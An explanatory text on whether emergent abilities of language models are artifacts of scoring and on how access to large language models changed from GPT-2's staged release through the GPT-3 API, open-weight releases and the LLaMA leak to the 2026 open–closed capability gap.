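In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match score counts the answer only if all ten are right, which happens with probability p¹⁰.

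| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

For ten-token answers, raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% adds less than 3 points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 32, even though each change removes an average of two wrong tokens per answer. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. On a 100-question test, a model that gets 60% of tokens right would score exactly zero more than half the time.

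Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 models gain arithmetic abilities suddenly as they grow, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores jumped, but the number of tokens that would have to change to correct an answer fell smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above zero. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed for BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. The team also made image-recognition models appear to gain an ability suddenly by giving credit only for getting several images right in a row.

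The argument works well for long answers but less well for some of the best-known cases, such as GPT-3's jump in two-digit addition from 11.9% accuracy at 6.7 billion parameters to 55.5% at 13 billion. Even if every answer had three digits and errors were independent, accuracy per digit would still rise from 49% to 82%. The 2023 experiments could not have shown a jump between those two sizes, because OpenAI's API offered only four sizes of GPT-3 and none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

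Multiple-choice tests need only one correct choice, so errors do not multiply in the same way. Scores can still jump if the model's probability for the right option rises slowly until it passes the others. Schaeffer's team found that LaMDA's jumps on such tests disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. They concluded that some reported cases of emergence were products of the scoring, but not that emergence never happens.

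### Plotting ability against loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their training loss instead of their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested each copy on 12 benchmarks.

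Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. The same pattern held in 28 smaller models, each trained from scratch on between 33 and 500 billion tokens. Within one training recipe, it made little difference to scores whether a developer lowered the loss by adding parameters or by adding text. Meta's published curves for LLaMA mostly fit this pattern, except early in the training of the 65-billion-parameter version.

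On eight of the benchmarks, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On MMLU, the GSM8K mathematics problems and their two Chinese counterparts, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. This threshold was the same for all three model sizes, but it does not apply to models trained on other text or with another tokenizer.

Du and colleagues then scored the two exam benchmarks by the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can change gradually, but the threshold remained. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before the threshold, but this need not mean that the model had become better at identifying the correct option. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option a probability of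 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in its guesses.

Chance in training may also produce some of the jumps. Every training run starts from random parameter values. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that on some tasks, scores from runs with different starting values fall into two clusters, one high and one low. A researcher who trains one model of each size may therefore see either a jump or a smooth rise on the same task, depending on which cluster each run falls into.

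In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the runs with 160 million parameters or more learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from run to run.

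The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the change. At the same time, some attention heads began attending to the earlier tokens the task required. Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump, which recovered most of the improvement.

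The experiments used very small models and simple tasks, mostly tested with a single prompt each, but they fit the conclusion of a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that scoring explains some, but not all, reported cases of emergence. They also suggest how overall loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly. If a model learns thousands of small skills at different times, its average performance changes gradually, and a larger model is more likely to have learned any particular skill by the end of training.

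## Access from 2018 to 2021: public weights, staged release and the GPT-3 waitlist

In 2018 and 2019, researchers could download GPT-1, BERT and T5 and run them on their own computers. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model for nine months. It did not release GPT-3's weights. From June 2020, people could apply to use GPT-3 through an API, and OpenAI kept a waiting list until November 2021.

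### Six levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts AI systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. A system's level largely determines whether outsiders can prompt the model, fine-tune it, inspect its parameters or run it privately.

| Level | Prompt | Fine-tune | Inspect parameters | Run privately | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
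| Fully closed | No | No | No | No | Gopher |
| Staged release | Released sizes | Released sizes | Released sizes | Released sizes | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Yes, on a website or in an app | No | No | No | ChatGPT |
| API | Yes, also from other programs | Sometimes | No | No | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough hardware | OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Yes | Yes | Yes, with training data and code | Yes, with enough hardware | GPT-J |

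With hosted and API access, the model stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can monitor how people use it, limit how much text they generate and revoke their access. Someone who downloads a model can change its parameters or remove its safety filters without the developer knowing. A fully open release, such as EleutherAI's GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, also lets outsiders study the training text and repeat the training.

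These levels don't form a perfect scale. "Staged release" describes timing, and anyone could download the smallest GPT-2 from the first day. Developers separately decide whether to give access to everyone or only to approved users. Solaiman notes that approval is an unreliable control on downloadable models, because people who receive the files can share them.

GPT-1, BERT and T5 were relatively open because their developers published both weights and code. T5 was the most open of the three, since Google also published C4, the web text used to train it. BERT was small enough for almost any research group to use. At four bytes per parameter, BERT-Large takes up about 1.4 gigabytes, while the largest T5 takes up 44 gigabytes. Open weights also allowed uses that the developer had not planned. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) gives the example of BERT's multilingual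 version, which people could adapt to languages with too little text to train a model from scratch.

### GPT-2's release in four stages

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and the smallest version of the model. It withheld the larger versions, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure that withholding the model was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped the delay would give others time to discuss the consequences.

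| Month in 2019 | Parameters (millions) | Share of full size | Released at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 | 8% | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 | 50% | Report on the release and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1,558 | 100% | Program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller GPT-2 models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and some accounts still use those numbers. The smallest model has the same number of layers and the same width as GPT-1, but its larger vocabulary adds between 7 and 8 million parameters.

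In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it had not announced these four stages. In May it adopted staged release as a policy and began sharing the two largest versions with selected partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the intervals between releases allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. The company judged the 355-million-parameter version safe enough to publish partly because many other groups could already train something similar.

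Four universities studied the models under partnership agreements. Researchers at Cornell asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI explains that a person had chosen some of the GPT-2 articles from a larger set, to imitate a disinformation campaign in which people select the best output. The 72% therefore reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

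Cornell researchers later had people rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2. The average scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. By these scores, the 774-million version, available since August, was already almost as convincing, so withholding the full model until November can have done little to keep people from being deceived by generated text.

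Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and found that it could produce propaganda for each ideology. Researchers at the University of Oregon examined bias in the model, and others at the University of Texas at Austin studied how well programs could detect text from fine-tuned versions of it.

OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which was not good enough to use alone. If 10 of 1,000 articles come from a model, a detector that classifies 95% of each kind correctly will catch nine or ten of them but also wrongly flag about 50 of the 990 human-written ones. OpenAI estimated that a practical system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

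OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full GPT-2 model in November. It had seen people discuss the model's potential for spam and phishing but had found no instances of either, and it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Nine months without strong evidence of misuse are also weak evidence about the full model, because the public had only smaller versions for most of that time.

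### How quickly others copied GPT-2

The day after the February announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) estimated the cost of reproducing the model. GPT-1 had taken a month to train on 8 graphics processors, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger. Renting ten servers with 8 processors each for a month, at $7.34 an hour per server, would cost about $50,000. Mistakes and experiments might double that. Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, expected another organisation to need at least a couple of months to reproduce it.

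Connor Leahy made one of the first attempts to reproduce GPT-2 at full size. Training took about a week, with interruptions, on a group of Google's TPU chips more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. His model performed much worse than GPT-2. *Addendum* reports a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2, and 44 on a set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 19. He thought his model might write worse than even the smallest GPT-2. OpenAI had not published all the details of its training, and differences in the settings greatly affected the results.

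Leahy decided not to release the model. He worried that someone could use it to build a better one more quickly, and had come to think that publishing it would undermine the case for caution. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also withheld the large versions of Grover, a similar model, at first, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator.

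By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size model. Later that month, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language models published one. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they adapted Grover's code and rebuilt GPT-2's training text from Reddit links. The work cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided, and they reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most test texts.

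The public could therefore download a model of this size more than two months before OpenAI released its own. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had appeared since August. It had kept to its schedule mainly to give future developers an example of a complete staged release.

The students' training dataset, OpenWebText, outlasted the model they trained on it. Interest in the dataset grew again during the chatbot boom, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

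### Arguments about withholding GPT-2

Many academic researchers thought OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for publicity. They saw the model as only a larger GPT-1 and thought calling it dangerous made it sound special. Howard agreed that it contained no great technical advance but thought the critics missed the point, because the public had not understood what such models could do until OpenAI demonstrated it. The available record does not establish OpenAI's motives. The company got a lot of attention, but it also faced months of criticism over the delay and published evidence that weakened its own case for caution.

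The Brown students argued that models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for recognising machine-written text, so withholding them hindered the people trying to detect it. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that the policy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

OpenAI's detector is evidence against part of this argument. OpenAI built it on RoBERTa, whose weights were already public, and trained it on samples of GPT-2's text. The company had published such samples from all four model sizes in May, so outsiders could do similar work without the full model. But OpenAI also found that detection depended heavily on how the text was generated and that fine-tuning a model made its output harder to recognise, and studying those problems in the full model required its weights.

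Howard also argued for release on the grounds that a government that wanted to influence an election could afford $100,000 for a copy of the model, while small organisations that might resist it could not. But he saw value in a delay, because computer security researchers who find a flaw usually warn the people affected before publishing the details, and he did not want AI developers to do less. In the end, he was undecided about whether OpenAI should release the model.

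The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* opposed releasing the full GPT-2. It argued that the model's frequent mistakes would offer little protection, because fake news does not have to be consistent or even convincing and only needs to repeat roughly what its headline claims. The problem with this argument is that it applies almost as well to the smaller versions, which OpenAI had already released or soon would.

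Reactions in August were mixed. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, whose members included OpenAI, called the staged release a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had achieved little because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director at the time, was more critical five years later. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that every misuse OpenAI predicted had occurred, but mostly much later, with far better models, and with less serious effects than he had expected. The most disruptive use was probably the mass production of poor-quality text to make money, which OpenAI had not listed. Clark also thought OpenAI had done too few experiments to support its warnings.

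OpenAI had imagined misuse by groups as skilled as itself. Clark found that abuse instead grew when simple interfaces such as ChatGPT let people without technical skills use the models. More open access may not always carry more risk, because a hosted chatbot can reach far more people than downloadable weights, even though it gives each user less control.

Clark suspected that withholding GPT-2 had increased the number of copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Nobody can test this, and some groups would have built similar models anyway. His point about cost is easier to support. He estimated that training a GPT-2-class model cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the later figure at $20. At either price, a developer could have kept the technology scarce for a few years at most.

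### Applying to use GPT-3

OpenAI announced its API on 11 June 2020, two weeks after publishing the GPT-3 paper. Users sent text to OpenAI's computers and received a continuation. Access began as a private beta, which was free for two months according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Early participants included Reddit, the study app Quizlet and the search company Algolia.

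Developers who wanted to use GPT-3 first joined a waiting list, and OpenAI reviewed them before letting them experiment with the model. Those who then built an app needed separate approval before offering it to the public.

In this second review, OpenAI asked who would use the app, how risky it was, how the developer would deal with misuse and how freely people could generate text. An app that turned any prompt into unlimited text was much easier to abuse than one that answered questions about a single product. Developers could reduce the risk by having a person check the output, filtering it or limiting its length. OpenAI said it would end access for uses that caused or were meant to cause harm, such as harassment, spam, radicalisation and campaigns that faked public support.

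### OpenAI's three reasons for an API

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the weights. It needed revenue for its research, large models were too difficult and expensive for most organisations to run, and an API let it respond to misuse.

The revenue argument is plausible, although OpenAI's announcements about the API in 2021 gave figures for use and none for income. In March 2021, apps were generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day. At about 1.4 tokens per word and 349 billion operations per token, the largest GPT-3 would have needed

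4.5 billion × 1.4 × 349 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP per day

to write them all. That is about 25 petaFLOP/s-days every day, so in less than five months the API would have used as much compute as GPT-3's training. Smaller models must have written some of the text, which lowers the total, but processing the users' prompts raises it. Demand on this scale could bring in substantial revenue. Publishing the weights would have let other companies sell the same service, which is a commercial reason to withhold them that OpenAI did not mention.

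OpenAI was right that few organisations could run the full model. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of four A100 processors. An API let small companies use the model without buying the hardware to run it.

This explains why OpenAI offered an API, but not why the weights had to stay private, since the company could have released them as well. It also does not apply to the seven smaller versions of GPT-3. The 1.3-billion-parameter version needs only 2.6 gigabytes, less than the full GPT-2, and OpenAI withheld it too.

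Of the three reasons, only control over misuse by itself required OpenAI to keep the weights. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back. Through the API, OpenAI could monitor use, tighten its rules and close accounts. It is hard to establish how much harm this prevented. In Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (November 2021), Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, said the misuse the company had identified was "really, really low". OpenAI's announcements did not report how many apps it had rejected or users it had removed.

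A low rate of misuse could mean that the reviews kept abusers out, or that few people wanted to abuse the model. OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2, which it could not control after release. The API's protection was also limited to OpenAI's own models. By August 2021, EleutherAI had published GPT-J, and AI21 Labs was selling access to Jurassic-1, a model slightly larger than GPT-3.

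The same restrictions served both safety and business, so the record cannot show which mattered more to OpenAI.

### Microsoft's licence

On 22 September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 for use in Microsoft's own products and services, as part of a partnership the two companies had formed the previous year. People often call the licence exclusive, though OpenAI's announcement does not use that word. Other companies could still use GPT-3 because OpenAI continued to offer it through its API.

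The deal weakened one possible defence of the API as a safety measure. OpenAI was willing to let another company use GPT-3 in its own products, so it had options between keeping the model on a single supervised service and releasing it to everyone. But a contract with one large company is much easier to enforce than rules for an unknown number of people who have downloaded the weights.

### Limits on outside research

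OpenAI ran a separate programme for academic researchers. In September 2020 it was admitting "a very limited number" of them and prioritising work on fairness and representation. OpenAI reported tens of thousands of applicants for this programme, but four days later it gave the same rough figure for all API applications, so the earlier number may have included non-academics.

Researchers with access could study what GPT-3 wrote, but not its parameters or internal calculations. OpenAI offered training on a customer's own examples in its launch announcement, but Solaiman describes the original API as allowing only prompts. Perhaps few users could fine-tune the model at first. OpenAI also said it was constantly upgrading the technology, which made experiments harder to repeat under the same conditions.

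Even the sizes of the models behind the API were not always clear. Solaiman reports that people used EleutherAI's collection of standard tests to infer them. Anyone with the weights could have simply counted the parameters.

Another problem was that OpenAI decided who could examine its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warns that researchers with early access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board choose the participants in a staged release. This would make researchers less dependent on the developer's goodwill, though the board could not give them the weights if the developer refused to share them.

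Some outside research on GPT-3 went ahead, and by September 2020 OpenAI had early results from academic partners at the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Middlebury had also studied GPT-2, and Solaiman cites research that found GPT-3 much more capable than GPT-2 of producing extremist text. An API can be enough for research like this, which examines a model's output.

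### From 300 apps to the end of the waitlist

More than 300 apps were using GPT-3 by March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Tens of thousands of developers were using the API, so at most about three apps existed for every hundred developers. Many were probably only experimenting, and the figures do not show how many proposed apps OpenAI had turned down.

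The company Viable used GPT-3 to summarise complaints from surveys and support messages. Fable Studio used it to write dialogue for a character in an interactive story. Algolia used it to build a search tool that, by Algolia's own measurements, answered complex questions correctly four times as often as BERT. Algolia could have downloaded BERT for free, but it paid to use GPT-3, which it could not own or inspect.

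OpenAI still reviewed every app. It could require developers to limit how quickly users generated text, verify users' identities or have a person check the output. It had also added a filter that labelled text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. The company set the filter to be cautious, so it mistakenly flagged harmless text more often.

On 18 November 2021, 17 months after the launch, OpenAI ended the waitlist. Developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress on safety. It cited models that followed instructions better (early forms of InstructGPT), tools for more truthful answers, the free content filter, app reviews and monitoring for misuse.

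The app reviews had existed since 2020 and the filter since at least March 2021, so neither explains why the waitlist ended in November. Competition may also have contributed. AI21 Labs had opened its own API in August, and Axios expected the end of the waitlist to help OpenAI's business grow. Welinder also defended gradual expansion on safety grounds, arguing that the company could build its tools and experience while the stakes were still fairly low.

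Developers still needed approval before launching an app to the public, and people outside the supported countries could not sign up. OpenAI also banned spam, deception, malicious software, political campaigning, the promotion of self-harm, and hateful, harassing or violent content. It banned adult content because its system could not reliably separate harmful uses from acceptable ones, but it intended to allow some once its filters improved.

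## Access from 2021 to 2023: unreleased models, open weights and undisclosed sizes

OpenAI ended the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021. Three weeks later, DeepMind described Gopher, which had 60% more parameters than GPT-3, but gave nobody outside the company access to it. Over the next two years, DeepMind and Google published detailed papers about models that outsiders could not use, while EleutherAI, Meta and others let people download theirs. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 but kept its size secret.

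### Models that only their developers could use

DeepMind's papers on Gopher and Chinchilla give the number of layers, the sources of the training text and the results of many tests. Google published similar details about PaLM in April 2022. Neither company released the weights of these three models or offered an API to them at the time.

Other researchers therefore had to rely on the developers' own scores, which came from different prompts and sets of tests. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a Stanford project, ran 30 models under the same conditions so that their results could be compared. Ten were open, 17 had limited access and three were closed, including Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft let the Stanford group test. Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, which had some of the best published results, were not included.

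Solaiman found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally more open, while more powerful ones tended to be closed, especially those from large companies. Developers may have been more cautious with models that could do more harm. The pattern could also reflect who built the models, since few organisations other than large companies could afford to train the biggest ones.

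### Limited access to Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM

In November 2021, a month after announcing Megatron-Turing NLG, Nvidia began offering "Megatron 530B" to businesses. VentureBeat (2021) reports that customers got code, instructions and an untrained model of the same size, but not the trained model, which Nvidia was using internally. An untrained model's parameters are still at their random starting values, so customers would have had to do all the training themselves. The smallest arrangement that Smith and colleagues measured used 280 servers for 48 days. At Nvidia's starting price of $199,000 each, those servers would have cost about $56 million.

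Nvidia announced access to the trained model in September 2022, as part of a cloud service for models with 3 billion to 530 billion parameters. According to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Launches Large Language Model Cloud Services* (2022), developers could apply for early access, which Nvidia expected to begin in October. They could use the model through an API or adapt it with a few hundred examples of their own. The adaptation method, p-tuning, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It trains a short sequence of artificial tokens, which the program adds to each prompt to steer the model towards a particular task. Nvidia later described the service as still in private early access, so it was not open to the general public.

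Google began offering PaLM on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4. *The next generation of AI for developers and Google Workspace* (Kurian, 2023) described an API in private preview for "select developers", with a waiting list to follow. Google started with one version, which it called efficient in size and capabilities, and promised other sizes soon. A separate group of trusted testers got access through Google's cloud platform.

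Eight weeks later, Google replaced PaLM in the API with PaLM 2 and opened the API to a public preview. James and Tokumine announced in *PaLM API & MakerSuite moving into public preview* (2023) that developers in the United States could sign up and build prototypes at no cost. Neither announcement mentioned the version of PaLM with 540 billion parameters, which was the main subject of the PaLM paper. The general public in the United States got access to PaLM 2 13 months after that paper and may never have had access to the 540-billion-parameter version.

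### EleutherAI, OPT and BLOOM

EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. It released each model with its weights, code and training text, under a licence that allows almost any use, including in commercial products. Its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, had the most parameters of any dense language model with public weights when it appeared in February 2022, but was only about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

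| Model | Weights available | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Who could get the weights | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | Mar 2021 | EleutherAI | 1.3 and 2.7 | Anyone | MIT licence, any use |
| GPT-J | Jun 2021 | EleutherAI | 6 | Anyone | Apache 2.0, any use |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Feb 2022 | EleutherAI | 20 | Anyone | Apache 2.0, any use |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | Meta | 175 | Approved researchers | Non-commercial research |
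| BLOOM | Jul 2022 | BigScience | 176 | Anyone | Commercial use allowed; list of banned uses |
| LLaMA | Feb 2023 | Meta | 7 to 65 | Approved researchers | Non-commercial research |
| Falcon 40B | May 2023 | Technology Innovation Institute | 40 | Anyone | Apache 2.0 after a few days |
| Llama 2 | Jul 2023 | Meta | 7 to 70 | Anyone who accepted the licence | Commercial use, with exceptions |
| Falcon 180B | Sep 2023 | Technology Innovation Institute | 180 | Anyone who accepted the licence | Commercial use; selling hosted access needs permission |
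| Mistral 7B | Sep 2023 | Mistral AI | 7 | Anyone | Apache 2.0, any use |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Dec 2023 | Mistral AI | 47 (13 active) | Anyone | Apache 2.0, any use |

Researchers waited two years for downloadable models of GPT-3's size. Meta designed OPT-175B to match GPT-3 and gave it to researchers who applied from universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta also published smaller versions for anyone to download, along with a logbook of the training run that recorded crashes, hardware failures and changes of settings.

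BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. The model covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Anyone could download it, but the licence forbids some uses, such as giving medical advice or generating text without making clear that a machine wrote it. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version has to apply the same restrictions.

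BigScience could take a violator of such a licence to court if it identified one, but it could not switch the model off. The restrictions also mean that BLOOM is not open source under the standard definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains and which excludes licences that discriminate against fields of use. Solaiman still places BLOOM in the most open category because her levels depend on which parts of a system outsiders can obtain, not on what the licence lets them do with those parts.

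### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and again reviewed researchers' applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Meta asked websites to remove them but continued to give the model to approved researchers. The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had also leaked the year before, 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service, according to Solaiman.

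The leak mattered more than a leak of OPT-175B would have, because Meta had trained LLaMA on enough text for smaller models to perform well. Meta's researchers reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests. At two bytes per parameter, that version takes up 26 gigabytes. Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which runs on an ordinary computer and stores each parameter in about half a byte. This reduces the 13-billion-parameter model to about 6.5 gigabytes and the 65-billion-parameter model from 130 gigabytes to about 33, with a small loss of quality.

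Fine-tuning also became much cheaper. At the 20 bytes per parameter that Smith and colleagues counted for training, updating all of a 7-billion-parameter model would take 140 gigabytes before activations. A method called LoRA, which Microsoft researchers had published in 2021, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small correction to some of the matrices. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, an attention matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 16.8 million. LoRA represents the correction as the product of two narrow matrices:

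(4,096 × 8) + (8 × 4,096) = 65,536 numbers

That is 0.4% of the original matrix, so the gradients and optimizer values take up very little memory. Hobbyists could adapt a LLaMA model on a single graphics card.

In mid-March, researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers generated with one of OpenAI's models. The data and training cost less than $600. Vicuna followed at the end of the month. Its developers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. They reported that it reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4.

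That figure overstated what such models could do. Researchers at Berkeley, led by Arnav Gudibande, tested models trained to imitate ChatGPT and found that people rated their answers highly because they had copied its confident, well-organised style. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, imitation did little to close the gap with ChatGPT unless the training examples closely resembled the test. Using a better base model helped much more. Similarly, people liked the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, although its training had not given it the abilities of the largest one.

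In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about the leak, asking how the company had assessed the risks and why its precautions had been so limited. Outsiders can more easily check what people built with LLaMA than how much harm they did with it, because people who run a model privately leave no record with its developer.

### Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral

Meta dropped the approval process for Llama 2 in July 2023. People who accepted a licence and filled in a form could use the model commercially. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed separate permission, which excluded Meta's largest competitors. The licence also barred people from using Llama 2's output to improve other language models. Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but did not release it because safety testing was unfinished.

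The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, first asked for a royalty on commercial products that used Falcon 40B, but dropped this condition within days. Falcon 180B, released in September, was slightly larger than GPT-3 and BLOOM and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The institute allowed commercial use of the model but required separate permission to sell access to it as a hosted service.

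The French company Mistral AI released its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a download link on social media. In December it did the same with Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token. Mistral released both under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has almost no restrictions, but did not say what text it had trained them on or how much.

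Open weights came with less and less information about training data. EleutherAI published its whole corpus, and Meta listed the sources and proportions for the first LLaMA. For Llama 2, Meta gave the number of tokens but described the sources only as publicly available. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) uses "open source" only for models released with their training data and code, and "open weights" for models such as Llama, which people can download and run but not reproduce. As of August 2026, none of 16 notable open releases provided the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

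### The gap at the end of 2023

In a memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over people building on open models. By December, the best open-weight models had roughly caught up with GPT-3.5 but were still clearly behind GPT-4. The table gives developers' reported scores on MMLU, the GSM8K mathematics problems and HumanEval, a test of writing short programs.

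| Model | Date | Access | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Jul 2023 | Open weights | 68.9 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| Qwen-72B | Nov 2023 | Open weights | 77.4 | 78.9 | 35.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Dec 2023 | Open weights | 70.6 | 58.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | Closed | 70.0 | 57.1 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Closed | 86.4 | 92.0 | 67.0 |

Alibaba's Qwen-72B was nine points behind GPT-4 on MMLU and almost 32 points behind in programming. The open-weight scores are for models not yet trained to follow instructions, which may account for part of the programming gap. On the other hand, GPT-4 was nine months old by then, and OpenAI had already released a newer version.

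The size of the gap depends heavily on the tests. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B was almost level with GPT-3.5. But SemiAnalysis, a research firm, combined four benchmarks, scaling each so that the best score of the period was 100. On this combined measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 70B scored 39.9.

### The gap in 2026

Researchers now usually express the gap as a length of time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. The four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on the index, a difference Epoch AI compares to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

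In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used another combined index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

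| Measurement | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed, Mozilla | Sep 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity index, Epoch AI | Oct 2026 | 6–7 months |
| General index, best open model, Raschka | Dec 2026 | 3 months |
| General index, best US open model, Raschka | Dec 2026 | 6 months |

A lag measured on one day depends on how recently someone released an open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open model had come out since. Epoch's average over several months is less sensitive to timing.

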